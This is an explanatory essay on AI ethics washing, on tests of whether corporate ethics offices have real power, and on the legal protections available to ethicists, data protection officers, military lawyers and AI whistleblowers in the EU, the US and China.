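*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. That definition includes a motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. Investigators were able to establish the psychologists' association's motive only because they had its emails.

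Critics who allege that ethics work has no effect don't need to prove a motive. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, distinguishes ethics washing from genuine ethics by whether policies become regular practice. Two companies could therefore publish identical principles while only one of them is ethics washing. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* describes an ethicist who joins a four-year government AI project after hearing that the team will put his recommendations directly into practice. Although everyone involved may have been sincere at the start, his colleagues then argue his recommendations away or ignore them.

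Ethics work can also have real effects and still displace regulation. Meta obeys its Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts, but Bietti predicted that the board would shield the company from courts and legislators and draw attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see. Meta's compliance doesn't refute that prediction, but a law the EU passed in 2022 partly does, because it covers those algorithms.

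### How an office becomes proof of compliance

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the idea of decoupling, which Ali and colleagues later applied to AI companies. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt the structures society expects of them, whether or not these help with the work, because doing so brings legitimacy and resources and helps them survive. Close inspection could show that a structure makes no difference, so organizations relax internal control and rely on good faith.

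An outsider can check whether a company measures the effects of its ethics reviews. A company that measures every click on its product but has never measured whether those reviews change anything is behaving as Meyer and Rowan would expect. This isn't conclusive evidence of ethics washing, because ethical results are hard to measure.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed what can happen when courts become involved. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. In a 1992 article based on a survey of 346 organizations, Edelman found that employers responded by creating visible symbols of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written rules. In later work, she and her colleagues traced how judges came to accept these structures:

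1. The law sets a broad duty and leaves the details open.
2. Employers create offices and procedures, and personnel specialists recommend them to other employers as good practice.
3. Lawyers mention the procedures in court, and judges begin to treat them as relevant.
4. Some judges accept the existence of a procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking how well it works.

In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could avoid liability in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. An employer with a good procedure deserves some credit, but a court may give the same credit to a procedure that employees have good reason to distrust.

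If a law required AI companies to have "appropriate" ethical oversight, the companies' existing offices could gradually define what the law meant without anyone blocking it.

### The 2025 test for symbolic ethics offices

Biddle and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for people who don't work at AI companies or understand the technology in detail. They define ethics washing as signaling a commitment to ethics that one's actions don't sufficiently match. The definition leaves out intentions because outsiders can't observe them. By this definition, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics isn't ethics washing.

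They don't specify how large the mismatch must be, but they suggest considering both its size and the harm it could cause. Exaggerating the safety tests of a system that could lead to a false arrest is worse than exaggerating something trivial.

The paper concentrates on one common form of washing, the symbolic ethics office. Such an office advertises that it promotes ethical values but doesn't actually do so, even if its staff are thoughtful and well-meaning. The argument has four steps:

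1. An office has power if it can get other parts of the organization to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
2. It has this power if it meets, at least to some degree, the paper's three conditions: coping with uncertainty, being hard to replace, and being central to other units' work.
3. An ethics office with power puts ethical limits on other units, so it isn't merely symbolic.
4. An ethics office without power can't do this, so it is merely symbolic.

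If a company closes its ethics office and carries on as before, that is evidence the office wasn't central. Biddle and colleagues think an ethics office is likely to have power only when somebody makes ethics matter to the company. They could be customers and campaigners, a government, or people the company needs, such as investors or engineers who threaten to quit.

Passing the test doesn't clear the company. A powerful office may be too small for the organization it monitors, may allow launches without review when a deadline is close, or may help to hide misconduct. Biddle and colleagues therefore suggest three groups of questions:

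- **Is it a real ethics office?** Does it give other units specific requirements, and can it justify them by the values it advertises? Can staff report problems to it in confidence?
- **Does it have power?** Which projects need its approval? Has it ever refused, and do other units comply?
- **Can it monitor the company, and can others monitor it?** What are its budget and staff? Who can dismiss its members? May former employees criticize the company?

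The last part of the test is interpreting the company's answers. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics becomes obliged to answer serious questions about it. Detailed, favorable information is good reason to think the office is real, while silence or a link to marketing material is good reason to suspect ethics washing. Other evidence could overturn that suspicion.

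### Objections to the test

The test's condition of centrality doesn't suit an office whose job is to refuse approval. If a company closed an ethics office that often delayed launches, the company's main work might speed up, and the office would look symbolic under the test because it had done its job. The condition works better where a law or contract requires the office's approval. The US government's Ethics Advisory Board met the condition in this sense, because research on in vitro fertilization couldn't get federal funding once the board had no members.

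An office can also use its power for the wrong purpose. It might become indispensable by getting products through review quickly, and it would then meet all three conditions without limiting anyone. The paper's own example of a co-opted office shows that an office can have power without using it ethically, so the third step needs more support.

Good advice often leaves no public trace, which is a more serious problem for outsiders. Suppose an ethicist tells a designer in the first week of a project that a chatbot shouldn't message lonely users who stay away. The designer agrees and never builds the feature. Outsiders see no refusal or delayed launch, so they can't tell the ethicist's office from a symbolic one. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they had their best experiences at the idea stage, so the most effective advice may be the least visible.

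A lack of public refusals doesn't prove ethics washing. A company could still describe some old cases with the names removed, or let an outside reviewer read a sample in confidence. If it has advertised its ethics and will do neither, it hasn't given outsiders a reason to trust it.

Silence is also ambiguous, because a company facing lawsuits may stay silent on its lawyers' advice. A large company, meanwhile, can pay people to write thoughtful replies. The test may also discourage openness, because a company can avoid it by no longer mentioning ethics. Biddle and colleagues leave open what to infer about a company that has made no ethical claims.

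*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) covers 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The 2024 articles contained "safe" and its variants 687 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that used "ethics" most often announced a new compliance chief and mentioned a previous job title of theirs that included the word.

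Anyone can repeat this search, so it gives outsiders a good test of what a company chooses to talk about, but not of what the company does. Staff may work on ethical problems under the name of safety, and some ethics workers avoid the word "ethics" because engineers respond better to other language. A company that rarely claims to be ethical also gives outsiders less to accuse it of under the 2025 definition.

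### A worked example: "ethics belongs to every team"

Suppose the company that makes the chatbot closes its ethics office and announces that all its teams now share responsibility for ethics, much as OpenAI said after its head of ethics left. Closing the office doesn't prove ethics washing, because Biddle and colleagues accept that a company might promote ethics through its general culture instead. With no office left to test, the outsider has to ask whether the teams do the work the office was supposed to do.

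Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but loses its influence on decisions, often under competitive pressure. One possible cause is that engineering, legal, policy, security and product staff each hold part of the responsibility, so it becomes unclear who has to act. The framework lists possible causes without measuring how often they occur, but it suggests where an outsider might look.

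| Question | Supports the claim | Counts against it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can delay a launch on ethical grounds? | A named person for each product | Only the manager whose target is the launch date | The release policy, if the company publishes it |
| Has anyone done so? | Launches delayed or changed, with written reasons | Years of launches and no example, even in confidence | Little, apart from leaks, court records or cases the company releases |
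| Do staff have time for it? | Hours set aside, and credit for raising problems | Promotion depends only on launches and growth | Job advertisements and interviews with former staff |
| Who handles problems that cross teams? | One person must decide | Each team refers the problem to another | Sometimes visible after a public failure |
| What happened to the office's work? | Other people took over its reviews | The reviews stopped | Whether its reports still appear, and where its staff went |
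| How does the company answer questions? | It gives a specific case and explains what changed | It sends its principles | The reply, or the lack of one |

A company's announcement that it is committed to ethics is almost no evidence of that commitment, since the company would make it whether or not it was true. Delaying a launch over an ethical concern, at real cost, is much better evidence, because a company that only wanted to look ethical would have little reason to do it.

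A journalist could begin by asking the company who can delay the chatbot's next feature, and requesting one example of a team changing a product on ethical grounds. Silence would be evidence against the company's claim about its ethics team, and a reason to keep asking, but not enough for an accusation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim is true at half of the companies that make it, and that 60% of those would give a specific example, compared with 20% of the others. Out of 100 companies, 60 would then give no example, and the claim would be true at 20 of them. Silence therefore lowers the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 33%. A specific example raises it to 75%, and more if a former employee confirms it.

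Outsiders can say little about why the company closed the office without internal messages or a witness. The effect on regulation is easier to investigate, because companies often put their arguments to legislators in writing. If the company opposes a law requiring a named person to approve each launch and cites its shared ethics as the reason, it is using that claim to resist regulation, even if every team believes it.

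## Which legal protections let an ethicist object safely?

Neither the EU nor the United States gives employees special legal protection for being ethicists, though both protect some advisers who do similar work. EU law forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job, and US law forbids Defense Department staff to interfere with military lawyers' advice. Whistleblower laws also protect people who report certain dangers. An ethicist can sometimes use these laws, but they give little help to someone who objects that a lawful product is morally wrong.

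### The data protection officer

Since 2018 the EU's data protection regulation has required public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer checks whether the organization obeys the law and advises it on risky projects. According to research cited in EDPB (2024), a report by the board of European data protection regulators, more than 700,000 organizations had a registered officer.

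Article 38 of the regulation, *Position of the data protection officer*, contains the rules described earlier, which stop the organization from instructing or punishing the officer and give the officer direct access to top management. It also requires the organization to involve the officer in all data protection issues in good time and to provide resources and access to the data.

These rules give the officer strong protection against removal and strong rights of access, but the company still chooses and pays the officer. A duty of secrecy prevents the officer from publishing objections, but they must cooperate with the regulator, so they can raise objections with one body outside the company. The article doesn't require management to respond to the officer's advice.

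The ban on dismissal depends on the employer's reason, as the EU's Court of Justice explained in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). A German company had dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, less than six months after appointing her. It said it was restructuring and would outsource both jobs. German courts ruled the dismissal invalid because German law, which is stricter than the EU's, requires just cause, and they didn't think the restructuring qualified. The Court of Justice held that countries may add such protection, provided it doesn't keep someone in the post who is unqualified or fails to do the work.

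The officer therefore relied on the German rule, and the EU rule alone might not have protected her. If an employer blames a reorganization, an officer relying on the EU rule has to argue about the employer's real motive. Reorganizations also ended DeepMind's health panel and OpenAI's specialist teams, so an ethicist would need protection closer to the German rule.

In *X-FAB Dresden*, a company removed its data protection officer, who also chaired the works council that represents its employees, at the request of a state regulator. The court said that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data, since the officer would then be reviewing their own decisions. It left the German courts to apply that test, and in June 2023 the Federal Labour Court decided that the two roles were incompatible.

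The same test would be useful for AI companies. A philosopher who writes the document that governs a model's behavior is deciding how the product works, and so shouldn't also be its independent reviewer.

### How well the rules work

In 2023, 25 European regulators examined how organizations treat their data protection officers. They contacted almost 62,000 organizations and officers and received 17,490 replies. According to the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*, most of the officers said they received no instructions about how to do their work. But 86% of the replies came from organizations, which the regulators warn may have described themselves more favorably than their officers would have.

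According to a less favorable summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, several regulators found that many officers could receive instructions or had other roles that might conflict with the job. Some officers lacked the resources to do the work, and some never learned why management had not followed their recommendations. Ten regulators were pursuing or planning formal investigations.

The best-known fines have been for conflicting roles. Belgium's regulator fined a telecommunications company €50,000 in 2020 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments. In 2022 Berlin's regulator fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer managed two companies whose data processing he was supposed to check. Such conflicts are fairly easy to prove because they show on an organization chart. Retaliation is harder to prove because the employer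 can nearly always offer another reason for what it did.

Chambers describes a Brussels case in which a dismissed officer said he had lost his job because of his data protection work, while his employer blamed poor performance. He claimed three months' salary for the breach of his protection and another 17 weeks' for unreasonable dismissal. A large company could easily afford both to get rid of a critic.

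An ethicist could also serve as a company's data protection officer, but that role's legal protection would cover only data protection work. In the earlier example of a chatbot that remembers its users' moods, the officer could safely object that the company had no legal basis for storing them. An officer who objected that users were becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot would have no more protection than anyone else, because that isn't a data protection matter.

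### Military lawyers and the firings of 2025

About 5,000 lawyers, called judge advocates, serve on active duty in the US armed forces. Each service has a senior lawyer, the judge advocate general. Section 7037 of Title 10 forbids any officer or employee of the Defense Department to interfere with the Army judge advocate general's ability to give "independent legal advice" to the Army's secretary or chief of staff. It gives the same protection to the lawyers who advise commanders in the field. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the other services have parallel rules.

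Bertrand reports in CNN's *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits* that Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, the Army's senior lawyer in early 2025, told the Army's chief of staff he was skeptical about using Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement. The Defense Department's acting general counsel told Berger to stop meddling in state affairs. The acting general counsel also refused to discuss the legal basis for mass firings of new civilian employees when Berger's office asked about it.

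On February 21, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Berger and the Air Force's senior lawyer, Lieutenant General Charles Plummer. According to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), the Navy's senior lawyer had already resigned after a few months, and an acting officer was doing the job. Hegseth said he didn't want lawyers who would be "roadblocks".

In Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military*, a former Navy lawyer thought the president had the authority to remove these officers. But he argued that calling them roadblocks cast doubt on whether the administration was respecting the spirit of the law on independent advice. That is a fair reading, because although the firing couldn't change the advice Berger had already given, his successor would know what had happened to him.

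PolicyRisk's *Judge Advocate General, Deputy Judge Advocate General, and General Officers* reproduces the Army statute and its amendments, which show how narrow the protection was.

| Action | What the statute does |
|---|---|
| A defense official orders the Army's senior lawyer to change advice to the chief of staff | Forbids it, but sets no penalty |
| A civilian lawyer refuses to discuss a policy with the senior lawyer's office | Doesn't mention it |
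| The administration removes the senior lawyer early | Sets a four-year term, but doesn't forbid removal |
| The department lowers the rank of the post | Allows it, because Congress dropped the rank requirement in 2016 |
| The secretary picks a successor with congenial views | Requires a recommendation from a board of officers and the Senate's consent |

Until 2004 the statute included a sentence allowing the president to end the appointment at any time. Congress removed that sentence when it added the ban on interference, but didn't replace it with a list of permitted reasons for dismissal. Lawyers could argue about what the deletion meant, but it didn't keep Berger in his post.

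A military lawyer's rank affects their access to meetings, and officials who keep a lawyer out don't need to interfere with the lawyer's advice. During the George W. Bush administration, senior military lawyers opposed harsh interrogation, but civilian officials left them out of the main discussions. Congress responded in 2008 by raising their posts from two stars to three. Hegseth returned the posts to two stars. A former senior defense official told Bertrand that a two-star officer sits against the wall at some high-level meetings and can't enter others.

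The firings also seem to have made other lawyers more cautious, although the evidence comes from a few anonymous interviews. Two serving military lawyers told Bertrand they were increasingly nervous about voicing independent legal opinions. Another said nobody was "trying to rock the boat or get noticed". The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had a robust system that let people disagree.

### What Congress changed afterward

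In December 2025 Congress required the defense secretary to tell the armed services committees within five days, and give a reason, when the government removes a senior service lawyer early. Defense One (2025) linked the provision to Hegseth's firings. A similar requirement would have been useful to the bioethicists whom the White House dropped in 2004 without an official explanation. But the notice comes after the removal takes effect, and the committees can't reverse it. The requirement also might not do much to deter a secretary who is willing to give a reason like "roadblock" on television.

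The duty also doesn't cover people who leave by choice. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He gave family reasons, and Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, reports no others. He may simply have wanted to live with his wife again after two years apart. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* describes provisions in both chambers' defense bills that would require similar notice about other senior generals and admirals.

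A statute that protects new legal advice doesn't prevent earlier opinions from being withdrawn. *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Air Force's senior lawyer, Major General Christopher Eason, withdrew all of his office's earlier opinions and policy memoranda and barred Air Force lawyers from relying on them. The reason may be innocent, such as replacing outdated guidance, but a junior lawyer who objects to an order can no longer cite an opinion that a general signed twenty years ago.

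Kubasiak (2025), a serving Army lawyer, thinks the trouble starts with how senior military lawyers are selected (*After JAG firings, a difficult truth about military legal independence*). Military lawyers choose their own leaders in a closed process, so an administration that disagrees with those leaders can settle the matter only by firing them. He suggests selecting the senior lawyers within the first 100 days of each presidential term, so that every administration has a chance to accept its advisers.

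This might prevent some firings, but only by letting the administration influence the appointment instead. Kubasiak himself worries that future presidents may pick agreeable lawyers over rigorous ones. He also asks whether the senior lawyers should need confirmation, but the statute already requires the Senate's consent. The Senate could use that power to ask each nominee about a time they told a commander no.

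### Why lawyers have more weight than ethicists

Military lawyers only advise commanders, who make the decisions. But a commander who ignores legal advice takes a risk, because US criminal law covers war crimes and a record of the warning could become evidence. An ethicist who calls a lawful strike morally wrong can't point to a similar risk.

Baker and colleagues distinguish advice on what the law requires from "prudential advice", such as which of two lawful options would look worse in a newspaper. Most ethical advice is closer to prudential advice. The statute protects only military lawyers, and only when they give legal advice, so it does not cover an ethicist on the Responsible AI staff.

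However, the ethicist may be able to benefit from a lawyer's protection. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, so the ethicist in the targeting example could take the test logs to a military lawyer, who could raise the same objection as a legal one. This wouldn't work for an objection to something clearly lawful, such as developing the tool at all.

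### The 2024 letter and the contracts behind it

Company ethicists usually have to rely on whistleblower law. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise.

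In June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over AI risks
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
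- to let employees discuss risks in public if they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signers mainly argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the AI risks that worried them weren't illegal. Ethicists face the same problem. But the letter concentrated on risks, and an ethicist may object to a practice because it is unfair or degrading without thinking it dangerous.

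### What whistleblower law covers now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly meets the demands in the letter. It forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to punish certain employees for reporting, or prevent them from reporting, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the act. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

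The monthly update gives the company a modest duty to respond, a protection very few ethicists have. Once employees show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This rule would have helped the officer in the Brussels case.

But SB 53 covers few ethicists and few ethical problems. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A chatbot that harms thousands of lonely people one at a time doesn't meet that definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee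 worried about how the armed forces use a model would probably need some other protection.

EU law protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers and former staff, and it has applied to breaches of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act since August 2026. A person who reports to the authorities and gets no proper response in time can go public and keep the protection. The directive is limited to breaches of EU law, but these include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, so an ethicist has some room to object when a company follows the AI Act's wording while undermining its aims. The Act does not cover purely military AI.

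US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights. The bill is pending and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

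The Whistleblower Protection Act protects civilian employees of the Defense Department who report illegality, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It doesn't cover disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes the decision involves one of these. If the material is classified, the employee has to use an authorized channel, such as an inspector general.

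| Law | Would an ethicist qualify? | Does it cover a lawful but wrongful practice? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only an employee who works on critical safety risks | Only if the danger is catastrophic |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, on staff or under contract | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Yes, on staff or under contract | If it creates a substantial and specific danger |
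| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most civilian federal employees | If it is a serious danger, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority |

Legislators have a good reason for these limits. If the law protected every moral objection, a company could hardly ever dismiss an employee who disagreed with its strategy, and courts would have to decide which objections were serious. A law could avoid that problem by protecting a role instead of a topic, as the EU does with data protection officers. The company would name an ethics reviewer and could not punish that person for a review, whatever its findings.

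### China's compulsory ethics committees

China's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, which ten government bodies issued on a trial basis in 2023, took effect that December. They require universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical questions.

A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the organization. Researchers apply before they start, and the committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, which the authorities arrange. These include projects on algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

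On paper, these committees have more power than almost any company ethicist in the West, because a project in their remit can't lawfully begin without their approval. Their independence is weaker, because each organization chooses and pays the members of its own committee. The measures require the organization to ensure that the committee works independently, but they don't give a member who votes no the protection from dismissal that a European data protection officer has. The government also decides which subjects are sensitive, so a member who objected to something the government wanted would have little protection.

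There is little public evidence about how the committees handle AI. Organizations must register the committees and report to the authorities, but don't have to publish refusals. Review failed in an earlier medical case. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. A committee can't stop a project it doesn't know about, so registration and inspection matter as much as its formal power to refuse.

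In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published separate draft rules for AI. The draft proposed local service centers that could conduct reviews for other organizations. A center with many clients would depend less on any one of them, but like Gujarat's pollution auditors, it could still lose business by being strict. The authorities could reduce that pressure by assigning the centers to projects.

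### Openness and balance in US advisory committees

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 protects the process by which outsiders advise the government. An agency that sets up a committee must make it "fairly balanced" in points of view and take steps to keep the appointing official and special interests from improperly influencing its advice. The committee must normally announce its meetings, hold them in public and release its papers. When a presidential committee makes a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about it or why it will do nothing.

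Courts have sometimes enforced the balance rule. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the law, partly because all its members came from law enforcement, and stopped its work until it complied. The psychologists' task force of 2005, with its Defense Department majority, would look doubtful by that standard, but the act didn't apply to it because a private association had set it up. Other courts have refused to judge balance, saying the act gives them no usable test.

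The Federal Advisory Committee Act has large gaps for military AI. An agency can close a meeting that would reveal classified information. Committees made up entirely of federal employees are exempt, so the Defense Department's internal Responsible AI council can meet in private or not meet at all. For committees the act does cover, a government official approves the agenda and can adjourn the meeting.

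The act also does not protect the members' seats. In early 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin dismissed hundreds of members of the department's advisory boards while the department reviewed the boards. They included the members of the Defense Innovation Board, which had drafted the AI principles. Austin was partly reacting to the outgoing Trump administration's rush of late appointments. The dismissals were lawful, and the board's reports stayed public because the members had already published them.
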